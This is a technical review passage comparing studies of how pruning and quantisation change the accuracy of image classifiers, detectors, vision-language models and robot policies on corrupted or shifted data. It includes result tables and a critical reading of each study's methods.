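Between 2019 and 2022, four research teams tested pruned image classifiers on shifted images and reached conflicting conclusions. Hooker and colleagues, and separately Liebenwein and colleagues, found that pruning did more harm on corrupted images than on clean ones. Diffenderfer and colleagues replied that the harm came from poorly chosen pruning methods, and that other methods made networks more robust. A year later, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, who included several members of Diffenderfer's team, examined which corruptions the gains came from. All the pruned networks were convolutional (they slide small filters across the image), so the results may not hold for vision transformers.

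### Corrupted ImageNet photographs

To choose a schedule for gradually pruning their ResNet-50s, Hooker and colleagues ran a small search for the settings that kept clean accuracy highest, so they did not tune the procedure for robustness.

They then tested the networks on ImageNet-C, averaging accuracy over the five severities of each corruption.

| Images | Dense | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity | Points lost at 90% | Relative loss at 90% |
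|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.68% | 75.02% | 72.60% | 4.1 | 5.3% |
| Brightness | 69.49% | 67.50% | 64.12% | 5.4 | 7.7% |
| Elastic distortion | 57.09% | 55.09% | 52.81% | 4.3 | 7.5% |
| Contrast | 42.30% | 41.34% | 38.04% | 4.3 | 10.1% |
| Zoom blur | 37.16% | 34.60% | 31.78% | 5.4 | 14.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43% | 42.01% | 32.88% | 12.6 | 27.6% |
| Shot noise | 43.82% | 39.88% | 30.80% | 13.0 | 29.7% |
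| Impulse noise | 42.23% | 37.91% | 25.29% | 16.9 | 40.1% |

The accuracies in Hooker and colleagues' appendix show that impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, caused the largest relative loss, 40.11%. In their text, they attribute this loss to shot noise. They also name brightness as the mildest corruption, with a relative loss of 7.73%, but elastic distortion, which stretches parts of the image, caused a slightly smaller loss.

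Relative losses make some of these corruptions look more different than they are. The pruned network loses 5.4 points on both zoom blur and brightness, but the relative loss is nearly twice as large for zoom blur because the dense network was already doing badly on it. On the nine corruptions in the appendix that don't involve noise, the pruned network loses about 5 points on average, barely more than the 4.1 it loses on clean images. It loses about 14 points on the three kinds of noise.

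If accuracy under shift fell by 1.24 points for each point of clean accuracy lost, the drop in clean accuracy would account for the whole average loss on the nine milder corruptions. That slope is ordinary, since it lies between the 1.11 and 1.69 that Recht and colleagues measured on their new test sets. For the noise corruptions, the slope would have to be about 3.5. The results are therefore strong evidence that this kind of pruning makes a network fragile to noise, but weak evidence that it makes a network fragile to blur, fog or changes in lighting.

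The dense network was about equally accurate on low-contrast images (42.3%) and images with impulse noise (42.2%), but pruning lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on the low-contrast images and 16.9 points on the noisy ones. The larger drop therefore isn't simply due to noisy images being harder to classify. If accuracy is a fair guide to how many inputs lie near a decision boundary, smaller margins can't explain the difference, and pruning must disturb the network's computations more when the image is noisy. However, accuracy is only a rough guide to margins. Forgetting rare training examples is also a poor explanation, since the noise affects common and unusual objects alike.

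At 70% sparsity, accuracy on noise-corrupted images had fallen by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.7 points on clean images. Increasing sparsity from 70% to 90% lowered accuracy on the noise-corrupted images by another 10 points.

The ImageNet-A results are hard to interpret because top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first guess, is below 1% and has little room to fall. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses, has more room. Pruning to 90% sparsity reduced it from 7.56% to 4.47% on ImageNet-A, a loss of 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 points on clean images. Excess error therefore rises when measured by top-5 accuracy but falls when measured by top-1 accuracy. Even at 50% sparsity, the network lost 1 point of top-5 accuracy on ImageNet-A and 0.4 points on clean images.

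Hooker and colleagues say in one place that their robustness figures come from 5 networks and in another that they come from 50, and their table has no error bars. Variation between training runs is unlikely to explain a loss of 13 or 17 points, but it could explain the differences of about a point among the other corruptions.

### How much pruning shifted data allow

Liebenwein and colleagues measured how far they could prune a network before its accuracy fell. They used prune potential, defined here as the highest sparsity at which the retrained network's error stays within half a percentage point of the dense network's. If a network keeps its accuracy on clean images up to 90% sparsity but loses accuracy in fog beyond 60%, an engineer who tests only on clean images will prune it too far.

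They measured this for six networks trained on CIFAR-10, two trained on ImageNet and one trained to label every pixel in Pascal VOC's photographs of everyday scenes. For the shifted data, they used corruptions at the middle severity. The table gives most of the results for pruning individual weights by magnitude.

| Network | Clean images | Mean over corruptions | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
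| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 82.3% | 4.6% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0% |
| DenseNet22, CIFAR-10 | 79.8% | 76.0% | 24.9% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% |
| ResNet101, ImageNet | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0% |
| DeepLabV3, Pascal VOC | 58.9% | 11.6% | 0% |

A prune potential of zero means that every pruned version tested lost more than half a point of accuracy on that corruption. ResNet20's prune potential fell to zero or nearly zero under Gaussian, impulse and shot noise, the same three corruptions that did the most damage in Hooker and colleagues' experiment. JPEG compression hardly changed how much the network could be pruned.

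VGG16 and WRN16-8 can both lose 98% of their weights on clean images, but under corruption VGG16's prune potential falls by 17 points and WRN16-8's by only 2. Liebenwein and colleagues suggest that noise may spread out across WRN16-8's wide layers and, because the network has relatively few layers, have fewer chances to grow from one to the next. They didn't test this explanation separately. They also count ResNet101 among the networks that genuinely have spare capacity, but that classification is generous because its prune potential is zero on at least one corruption.

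Prune potential can make a small difference in accuracy loss look large. Suppose pruning a network lowers accuracy by 0.4 points on clean images and 0.6 points on noisy ones, at every sparsity up to 90%. The margin is 0.5 points, so the potential is 90% on clean images and zero on noisy ones. Liebenwein and colleagues repeated the ResNet20 analysis with margins from 0 to 5 points. The potentials rose with the margin but still varied greatly between corruptions.

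Excess error gives a better sense of how large the effect is. Averaged over the corruptions, it rose in ResNet20 by up to about 2 points with weight pruning and up to 3 with filter pruning. It also tended to rise with sparsity in most of the other networks, but not noticeably in WRN16-8 or ResNet101. These average losses are modest, but the differences between individual corruptions are much larger.

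Filter pruning could generally remove a smaller share of a network's weights than weight pruning could. When the filters with the smallest total weights were removed, VGG16 could lose 85.4% of its weights on clean images but only 66.3% under corruption. For DenseNet22, the share rose from 47.4% to 58.2%. ResNet18 on ImageNet could lose only 13.7% of its weights this way even on clean images, so its nearly identical 13.5% under corruption is not evidence of robustness.

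A pruned network can be less accurate under shift even when it classifies images much like its parent, the dense network it was pruned from. Liebenwein and colleagues took 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images and, for each network, found the 10% of pixels that mattered most to its prediction. Pruned networks could classify an image confidently from the pixels that mattered most to their parent, but a separately trained dense network could not. When random noise was added to the images, the pruned networks' predictions also matched the parent's more often than the separately trained network's did.

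### Retraining on corrupted images

To find out whether the losses came from having too few weights or from the way the networks learned, Liebenwein and colleagues trained new CIFAR-10 networks on a mixture of clean and corrupted images, and used the same mixture when retraining after each round of pruning. They mention nine corruptions but list eight plus the clean images. They kept other corruptions for testing.

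| Type | Used in training | Kept for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Impulse, shot | Gaussian |
| Blur | Motion, zoom | Defocus, glass |
| Weather | Snow | Brightness, fog, frost |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation | JPEG compression |

The repair worked well with weight pruning. VGG16's potential on the held-out test sets averaged 97.0% and was 96.8% on the worst of them, compared with 80.9% and zero after ordinary training. ResNet20's potential averaged 84.7% and was 72.6% on the worst test set. These gains are approximate because the averages in the two experiments cover different sets of corruptions, but that difference can't explain a rise from zero to 96.8%.

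A VGG16 with 3% of its weights can evidently handle a wide range of corruptions about as well as its dense parent, so a shortage of weights can't be the main reason pruned VGG16s did badly after ordinary training. Liebenwein and colleagues think pruning weakens implicit regularisation, the tendency of the standard training algorithm to settle on well-behaved solutions when a network has many more weights than it needs. They think training on corrupted images makes up for this. That would explain the results, but they did not measure implicit regularisation directly.

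The results for filter pruning suggest that capacity still matters. With the simple filter method, VGG16's mean prune potential under corruption fell from 66.3% after ordinary training to 41.5% after training with corrupted images, and four of the six networks had lower potential than after ordinary training. Prune potential compares each pruned network with the dense network it came from. A dense network that handles corruption well is harder to match, and a network that has lost whole filters may not have enough capacity for everything the dense network learned.

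Liebenwein and colleagues also point out that the held-out corruptions were fairly similar to those used in training. Training on shot and impulse noise prepares a network well for Gaussian noise, and every type of corruption in the test appeared in training in some form. They expect the earlier losses to return under shifts that differ more from the training data. Barsbey and colleagues found in 2025 that a network trained for compressibility withstood heavy pruning better, which also suggests that training matters.

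Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning where unexpected shifts may occur, and recommend pruning fully only when training can cover every shift the network will meet. This seems too strict for a network like WRN16-8, whose prune potential barely changed. But clean test accuracy did not distinguish WRN16-8 from VGG16, so an engineer would need shifted test data to know which was safe to prune. Liebenwein and colleagues therefore recommend holding out a whole test distribution in addition to the usual test set.

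### Lottery-ticket pruning

Diffenderfer and colleagues argued that these earlier results reflected unsuitable pruning methods or networks with too little spare capacity. They compared six methods on five networks from the VGG and ResNet families, at sparsities of 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%. They trained each combination five times on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C.

Two of the methods are traditional. In fine-tuning, the engineer trains the network, removes the smallest weights all at once and trains the rest a little longer at the low learning rate used at the end of training. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.) Gradual magnitude pruning, which Hooker and colleagues also used, removes weights during training. Its usual schedule, which Zhu and Gupta proposed in 2017, sets the sparsity at step $t$ to

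$$s_t = s_f\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{t - t_0}{T}\right)^3\right]$$

where $s_f$ is the final sparsity, $t_0$ is the step at which pruning starts and $T$ is the number of steps it lasts. On the way to 90%, sparsity reaches 52% after a quarter of the schedule and 79% after half. The last weights go slowly, which gives the network time to adjust when it has few left.

The other four methods come from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that could reach the large network's accuracy if trained alone from the same starting weights.

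To look for such tickets, weight rewinding trains the whole network and removes the smallest weights, traditionally 20% of those remaining. It then resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrains, repeating the cycle until the network is sparse enough. Learning-rate rewinding follows the same cycle but keeps the trained values of the surviving weights and resets only the learning rate to its earlier, higher level, so the network can make large adjustments after each round of pruning.

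Edgepopup gives every connection a fixed random weight and an adjustable score, and the network uses only the connections with the highest scores. Training changes only the scores, so connections drop out or return until the remaining subnetwork classifies well. Biprop adds quantisation to the same search by restricting the remaining weights in each layer to two values, one positive and one negative, so each weight can be stored as a single bit.

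Fine-tuning and gradual pruning lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, especially at high sparsity, which agrees with the earlier studies. Both rewinding methods produced moderate gains on clean and corrupted images. Edgepopup and biprop produced larger gains on corrupted images, sometimes even when their clean accuracy was slightly below the dense network's. At high sparsity, these two worked better in larger networks, presumably because a larger random network contains more subnetworks to choose from.

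The gains from edgepopup and biprop are more surprising than those from rewinding. Rewinding may help on corrupted images only because it makes the network more accurate overall, which usually improves accuracy on corrupted images too. But a network that loses a little clean accuracy and does better on corrupted images has become more robust than its clean accuracy would predict. Diffenderfer and colleagues report such gains in effective robustness for some of their VGG-style networks. Tests with and without binary weights suggested that restricting weights to two values was not the only cause.

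To check that the result did not depend on the particular corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, they added wave patterns to the test images, one frequency at a time. Low frequencies produce broad bands of light and dark, and high frequencies produce stripes a pixel or two wide. In an eight-layer convolutional network at 80% sparsity, edgepopup and biprop reduced the error rate at nearly every frequency, by up to 50 percentage points. Rewinding produced smaller reductions across much of the range. The traditional methods increased the error rate at more frequencies than the other methods did, by 10 points at some.

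Some of the gains from learning-rate rewinding may come from extra training. Removing 20% of the remaining weights per round takes about 13 rounds to reach 95% sparsity. The network is retrained each round, so the final weights have had far more training than those of an ordinary dense network. Training the dense network for equally long would test this explanation. Extra training is less likely to explain gains from weight rewinding, which resets the weights to earlier values each round. It can't apply in the same way to edgepopup or biprop, which leave the weights at their random starting values.

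Pruning also worked well alongside other ways of improving robustness. Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a wide ResNet with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training image, and pruned it to 96% sparsity with learning-rate rewinding. It scored 91.24% on CIFAR-10-C, more than 2 points above a smaller dense ResNeXt-29 trained with AugMix. Because the two networks differ in size and design, this comparison doesn't show that pruning improved the wide ResNet.

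They also combined six pruned networks, half trained with AugMix and half with added Gaussian noise, and for each test batch used the half whose training images were more similar to it. The combination scored 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.75% on CIFAR-10-C, slightly better than the best published results in 2021, and needed 54 megabytes, compared with 94 for the previous leader. The 54-megabyte figure assumes hardware that can exploit sparse weights.

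### Where the results agree

Diffenderfer and colleagues' explanation fits the results of Hooker and colleagues, who used gradual magnitude pruning, a method that also lost robustness in the later comparison. It fits the results of Liebenwein and colleagues less well. They kept the trained weights after each round of pruning and repeated the full training schedule with its original learning rates, which is essentially learning-rate rewinding. With this method, most of their networks had a prune potential of zero on at least one corruption, whereas Diffenderfer and colleagues found that it improved average robustness.

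These results conflict partly because the studies measure robustness differently. Liebenwein and colleagues' VGG16 made 1 point fewer errors on clean images after losing 98% of its weights. Suppose a network like this also became 0.4 points more accurate on corrupted images. Its excess error, the gap between its error on corrupted and clean images, would rise by 0.6 points. Liebenwein and colleagues would count that rise as a loss of robustness, while Diffenderfer and colleagues would count the 0.4 points as a gain.

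Averaging can also hide losses. CIFAR-10-C has 15 corruptions, and a network that gains 1 point on 12 of them and loses 2 points on the other three is 0.4 points better on average, but its prune potential on those three would still be zero. The two sets of results are therefore compatible if learning-rate rewinding helps slightly on most corruptions and hurts on noise.

Diffenderfer and colleagues' other explanation, network size, has mixed support. The small ResNet20 did lose a good deal of potential under corruption. But VGG16, which could lose as large a share of its weights as WRN16-8 on clean images, was much less robust to pruning.

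Fridovich-Keil and colleagues went further by grouping the corruptions by frequency. They subtracted each original CIFAR-10 image from its corrupted version and measured the frequencies in the difference. Brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow mostly changed low frequencies. Blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression mostly changed middle frequencies, and Gaussian, impulse and shot noise mostly changed high ones. The researchers tested three network designs with the same six pruning methods and sparsity levels.

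The robustness gains of edgepopup and biprop were on high-frequency corruptions. Sometimes the edgepopup and biprop networks with lower clean accuracy even had higher accuracy on these corruptions. Both methods help with the three kinds of noise, which in the earlier studies did by far the most damage to Hooker and colleagues' pruned networks and reduced the potential of Liebenwein and colleagues' ResNet20 to zero or nearly zero.

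Two studies could reach opposite conclusions about robustness in general when their pruned networks differ mainly in how they respond to noise. The three noise corruptions make up a fifth of CIFAR-10-C, so a gain of 20 points on each would raise the average by 4 points even if accuracy on the other corruptions stayed the same. In Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet-C results, noise accounts for three of the 12 corruptions they list and nearly half of the accuracy lost at 90% sparsity.

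The frequency account does not explain why edgepopup and biprop reduced errors at low frequencies too in the wave-pattern tests. High-frequency noise is also a narrow kind of shift. Cameras produce it in poor light, but it has little to do with a new location or an unusual object.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested pruned networks on only one natural shift, CIFAR-10.1, which differs from CIFAR-10 mostly in the low frequencies. For shifts of this kind, a pruned network's clean accuracy generally predicted its shifted accuracy well, regardless of the pruning method. This is some evidence that, on new photographs from a similar source, pruning does little damage that clean accuracy doesn't reveal. But they fitted their lines across networks with different amounts of pruning, so a good fit mainly shows that pruned networks are predictable from one another, not that they match dense networks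 of the same clean accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 also has only about 2,000 images, so a score of 85% is uncertain by about 1.6 points either way.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also looked for a network property that could explain the differences. One candidate was the Jacobian norm, which measures how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. It was rarely a good predictor, but among networks pruned by rewinding, those with lower norms did better on mid-frequency corruptions.

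Another test measured how soon a network changed its answer as one image's low-frequency amplitudes were gradually replaced with another's over 100 steps. Amplitude is the strength of each frequency in an image. The phase, which is the position of each frequency and carries most of the information about edges and shapes, stayed the same. People can still recognise the object at the end of the sequence, so a robust network should keep its answer for many steps. The number of steps predicted accuracy on shifted images in some cases, particularly after pruning with edgepopup and biprop, but it explained little of the accuracy under high-frequency noise. No single property explained robustness across all the shifts.

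Training on altered images helped most when the alterations and the test corruption had similar frequencies. Training with AugMix worked well for contrast and defocus blur, and training with added Gaussian noise worked well for Gaussian and impulse noise. This supports Liebenwein and colleagues' warning that their repair worked partly because the test corruptions resembled the training ones.

### Object detection by day and night

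Driving software has to locate objects as well as name them. In *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* (2021), Cygert and Czyżewski pruned Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of an image and then classifies what is in them. They used gradual magnitude pruning, trained each version five times and measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places boxes around them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

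On Cityscapes, a set of daytime street scenes mostly from Germany, the detector kept its score of 0.352 on clean images after losing 30% of its filters. Its score fell from 0.152 to 0.134 on images with weather corruptions and from 0.049 to 0.037 on blurred images. Pruning could not lower the score on noisy images, because the dense detector already scored 0.0 on them.

Cygert and Czyżewski then trained the detectors on images with random colour changes, blur and Gaussian noise. The dense detector's score on noisy images rose to 0.194, high enough to measure a loss from pruning. Removing 95% of the weights cut it to 0.064, a relative loss of 67%, while the scores on clean and blurred images each fell by about 11%. Training on noise greatly helped the heavily pruned detector, but it still scored well below the dense one on noisy images. Liebenwein and colleagues had better results with classifiers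 on CIFAR-10, possibly because street scenes are a harder task that leaves a network less spare capacity.

The pruned detectors also lost more on some objects than on others. Removing 70% of the filters from the detector trained on altered images lowered its score from 0.577 to 0.559 on cars and from 0.222 to 0.100 on trains. Counting rare classes more heavily during training raised the pruned detector's score on trains to 0.184. It raised the overall score by 0.019 for this detector and by 0.007 for the dense one. It gave no particular benefit to detectors with individual weights removed.

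To test a natural shift, Cygert and Czyżewski trained detectors on daytime images from EuroCity Persons, a collection of street scenes from 12 European countries, and tested them on nighttime images.

| Training images | Pruning | Day | Night | Lost by day | Lost by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.468 | 0.392 | | |
| Ordinary | 95% of weights | 0.414 | 0.331 | 0.054 | 0.061 |
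| Ordinary | 70% of filters | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| Altered | None | 0.456 | 0.419 | | |
| Altered | 95% of weights | 0.399 | 0.363 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| Altered | 70% of filters | 0.418 | 0.381 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

After ordinary training, heavy pruning lowered scores somewhat more at night than by day, and the difference was larger for pruning filters than for pruning weights. Removing half the weights did not lower the night-time score, which went from 0.392 to 0.396. These differences are far smaller than those for noise. Training on altered images nearly eliminated the additional night-time loss, even though none of the detectors had trained on a night scene. It lowered every daytime score by about 0.01 but raised the pruned detectors' night-time scores by 0.03 to 0.04.

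## Experiments on quantised models

In a direct comparison, quantising to 8 bits did much less damage under distribution shift than pruning. At 4 bits the results depend on the model and the quantisation method, and the models tested at 3 bits lost about 5 points or more.

### Quantisation compared with pruning and distillation

In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) compared the three kinds of compression on Office-31, a set of 4,110 photographs of 31 kinds of office object, taken from Amazon product pages or shot with a webcam or digital SLR camera. They fine-tuned five ImageNet-trained ResNets, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, on photographs from one source and tested them on the others. They then pruned whole filters and retrained, distilled larger networks into smaller ones, or stored weights and activations in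 8 bits instead of 32 with no further training.

The table shows how many points of accuracy ResNet-50 lost after training on the Amazon photographs. The original takes up about 90 MB.

| Compressed version | Approximate size | Amazon | Webcam | SLR camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantisation | 23 MB | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Pruned to 11.2 million weights | 43 MB | 2.1 | 15.5 | 10.4 |
| Distilled into a ResNet-18 | 43 MB | gained 0.4 | 10.9 | 14.3 |
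| Pruned to 4.5 million weights | 17 MB | 14.6 | 49.6 | 45.8 |

The quantised network is about half the size of the moderately pruned one and lost far less accuracy on the new cameras. Averaged over the five ResNets, quantisation lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the Amazon photographs and 1.2 points on the others, so excess error fell slightly. That fall is too small to mean much. The Amazon test set has fewer than 300 images, so a single accuracy figure is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way.

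The comparison puts pruning at a disadvantage, though. The pruned networks were retrained on at most about 2,500 Amazon photographs, so they had little chance to relearn the general visual features from ImageNet that pruning had removed. Retraining on ImageNet might have narrowed the gap. The starting network also mattered. A ResNet-18 pruned to 4.5 million weights averaged 66.2% over all six shifts between sources, while a ResNet-152 that lost 92% of its weights to reach the same size averaged 20.1%.

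The distilled network's losses mostly reflect its smaller size. The ResNet-18 distilled from ResNet-50 averaged 68.6% over the six shifts, almost the same as an ordinary ResNet-18 at 68.8%.

Shen and colleagues also added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. With the stronger noise, quantisation raised accuracy by 13 points for ResNet-18 and 16 for ResNet-50, but lowered it by 2 to 6 points for the other three networks. Attacks that follow the network's gradients barely affected the quantised models, but Shen and colleagues attribute this to rounding, which hides the gradients from the attacker. An attack designed to get around the rounding could still succeed.

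### From 8 bits to 2

In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) tested a lower precision, 4 bits. They quantised only the weights of ResNet-50 and three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, and used no calibration data. The DeiT models lost only 0.5 to 0.9 points of accuracy on clean ImageNet images, but DeiT-small lost much more on the most severely corrupted images in ImageNet-C.

| DeiT-small weights | Clean images | Mean over four corruptions |
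|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 79.9% | 34.0% |
| 4 bits | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| 3 bits | 73.6% | 12.1% |
| 2 bits | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The four corruptions are low contrast and the three kinds of noise. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues picked them as worst cases, so the averages exaggerate the typical drop in accuracy. An engineer choosing a precision would notice the 6-point drop in clean accuracy at 3 bits, but could miss the damage at 4 bits, where clean accuracy falls by less than 1 point while accuracy on these corruptions falls by 4.5. The drop under corruption grows about fivefold from 4 bits to 3. This is close to the fourfold rise per bit that the loss expansion predicts, although that prediction concerns the loss rather than accuracy.

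The same study used PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Each model was trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Quantising DeiT-small to 4-bit weights left its accuracy on the training styles at 96.4% but lowered its accuracy on sketches from 68.6% to 64.6%.

The sketch result is the worst of 16 combinations of model and style. The next three losses were 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 points. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues give no overall average, but if these are the four largest losses, as they state, the average over all 16 combinations can be at most about 1.3 points. The evidence for a general loss on new styles is therefore much weaker than the sketch result suggests.

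However, the models were only partly quantised. ResNet-50's file for PACS was 90.03 MB both before and after quantisation. Its ImageNet file shrank by 6.8 MB, about as much as quantising only the final layer would save. Its tiny losses are therefore almost no evidence of how a 4-bit ResNet behaves. DeiT-small shrank to 31% of its original size, but storing every weight in 4 bits would have left about 13%. A model with 4-bit weights throughout might lose more.

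At that size, there is no clear sign that rounding does less damage than pruning. Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50 at 70% sparsity kept a similar share of its original storage, ignoring the space needed to record which weights remained. It lost 3.4 points under Gaussian noise, compared with 4.3 for the rounded DeiT-small. The comparison is rough because the architectures and noise severities differ and the pruned network benefited from further training.

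### Repairing a 4-bit model

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues also tried to recover the lost accuracy without retraining the whole network. Their method, Recti-Q, freezes the quantised model and adds a small trainable correction to its final layer:

$$z = W_q u + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAu$$

Here $u$ holds the features that reach the final layer, $W_q$ is that layer's quantised weight matrix and $z$ holds the class scores. $A$ reduces the features to $r$ numbers, $B$ turns those numbers into corrections to the class scores, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the corrections. $B$ starts at zero, so the corrections have no effect at first. Training uses only clean images or familiar styles, and can also use the original model as a teacher.

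The repair recovered 1.2 of the 4.0 points that DeiT-small had lost on sketches and 2.7 of the 5.6 points it had lost on low-contrast images. Under noise, it recovered at most 0.4 of about 4 points. At 3 bits, it recovered 2.2 of the 22 points lost to quantisation on the four corruptions.

Some of these gains may have little to do with quantisation. Under impulse noise, ResNet-50 had lost only 0.15 points to quantisation, yet the correction improved it by 7.4, so further training of the final layer evidently did more than repair rounding errors. Applying the same correction to the full-precision models would show how much of the improvement comes from that repair.

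### Robot policies on altered tasks

*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) tested quantised robot policies, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It ran four policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and on LIBERO-plus, which changes the camera angle, robot starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background, sensor noise or object layout in those tasks. Each quantised policy and its original ran on the same altered tasks.

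Plain rounding needs no calibration data. AWQ uses calibration data to rescale the weights before rounding, which reduces the errors in weights that multiply large activations. GPTQ uses calibration data to adjust the weights it has not yet rounded, to compensate for earlier rounding errors. ActQuant and QuantVLA are newer methods for robot policies.

The table separates the original policy's drop on altered tasks from the change that 4-bit quantisation adds. All figures are percentage points of task success.

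| Policy | Original's own drop | Plain rounding | AWQ | GPTQ | Robot-specific method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.9 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −2.3 (ActQuant) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 14.8 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −4.2 (QuantVLA) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.6 | −0.6 | −1.3 | +0.1 | −4.9 (ActQuant) |
| UniVLA | 40.2 | −2.0 | −4.3 | −1.5 | |

Most of the failures on altered tasks already occur in the original policy, before quantisation. With 8-bit weights, no policy lost measurable robustness. With 4-bit weights, the general methods added no significant loss on three of the four policies, but they did on UniVLA. This may be because UniVLA selects its movements from a set of discrete codes while the others output continuous values, but one policy is too few to establish that.

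AWQ and GPTQ were not significantly more robust than plain rounding on any policy, and on UniVLA AWQ was 2.4 points worse. The tests could reliably detect differences of roughly 2 points, so a smaller benefit is possible. The result suggests that calibration adds little robustness at 4 bits. It is also some evidence against the worry that tuning a model to familiar data makes it fragile elsewhere, because GPTQ tuned every policy to ordinary task images and did about as well as plain rounding, which used none.

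QuantVLA shows how a standard benchmark can miss damage from quantisation. The quantised model lost only 0.2 points on GR00T's standard tasks. It scored slightly above the original on the mildest alterations, but on the most severe ones its success rate was 43.8%, compared with 56.2% for the original. This growing loss fits the margin argument, since harder tasks leave more decisions so close that rounding can change them.

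The way QuantVLA quantises activations may also contribute to the loss. It rounds them to 8 bits and fixes their scales after the first requests it receives, so it may cut off larger activations from later images. Bukhari and colleagues say they cannot attribute the loss to activation rounding alone, and separating the causes would require testing the same policy with and without activation rounding.

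At 3 bits, the specialised method ActQuant did no better than plain rounding. With ActQuant, π0.5 lost 5.3 points on altered tasks and 2.5 on standard tasks, compared with 4.8 and 1.3 with plain rounding.

The software that runs a policy can affect results as much as the quantisation method. The same 16-bit π0.5 file succeeded on 86.6% of altered tasks with Bukhari and colleagues' inference engine but 82.9% with ActQuant's, although the success rates on standard tasks were within half a percentage point of each other. π0.5 produces each sequence of movements by gradually refining random noise. ActQuant's engine reuses one noise sample, so a robot whose movement fails may keep repeating it. Using a fixed sample on the other engine reproduced about half of the gap. Anyone who compared ActQuant's quantised model with the original running on the other engine would have mistaken the whole 3.7-point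 gap for an effect of quantisation.

Quantisation also caused one failure that average accuracy would barely show. With AWQ, a single camera frame produced an activation too large for the 16-bit number format and crashed the server. The frame came from a standard task, and no other method failed when given the same frame.

### Noise, unusual images and confidence

Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, found that quantisation can improve some kinds of robustness while reducing others. They tested ten vision-language models, including versions of CLIP. These models classify an image by comparing it with written class names. They applied 16 quantisation methods with 8-, 6- or 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Half the methods worked on finished models, and the other half fine-tuned them with simulated rounding on 1,000 captioned images.

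Successful 8-bit quantisation raised accuracy on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images by a relative average of 8.9%. The corruptions were Gaussian noise, defocus blur and changes in brightness and contrast, all at medium severity. Accuracy fell slightly on natural shifts, which included ImageNet-A and collections of sketches and artistic renditions.

These averages, including the gain under noise, cover only "successful" models, meaning those that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary images. This restriction is important because, across the study's runs, 44% of evaluations of post-training methods and 25% of evaluations of quantisation-aware training lost more than 5%. The gain does not directly conflict with the losses in *Recti-Q*, which came from 4-bit weights, a different kind of model and the most severe noise.

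Bouguerra and colleagues also tested whether quantised models relied more on backgrounds. They compared accuracy on photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, and expressed the drop as a percentage of accuracy in usual surroundings. The table shows how many percentage points quantisation added to this drop.

| Method | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
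| Simple post-training quantisation | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| Quantisation-aware training | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Rotation with learned scales | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Reducing precision from 8 bits to 6 changed little, but reducing it to 4 did considerable harm with every method. Rotation helped most. It mixes the features before rounding so that a few extreme values no longer stretch the grid. Its effect on the gap was not significant at 8 or 6 bits.

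Quantisation had a different effect on how well models' confidence matched their accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. (This is separate from the calibration data used in quantisation.) At 8 bits, nearly 40% of evaluations showed lower calibration error after quantisation, but only 8.5% showed both lower calibration error and higher accuracy. Post-training methods generally made calibration worse, especially when they also quantised the part of the model that processes text. Quantisation-aware training reduced calibration error by about 5% in relative terms.

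A single adjustment to the scale of the class scores then reduced the average error of fully quantised models to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the originals. This comparison overstates the benefit of quantisation because the originals did not receive the same adjustment, which would probably produce some of the improvement in a full-precision model too.

How well a model tolerated rounding depended partly on its spare capacity. When Bouguerra and colleagues randomly removed weights, the models that lost the most accuracy also tended to lose the most under post-training quantisation (correlation 0.91). Size was not the only factor, since a small model trained on carefully filtered images did better on this test than a larger one trained on noisier web data.

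### Code generation from altered prompts

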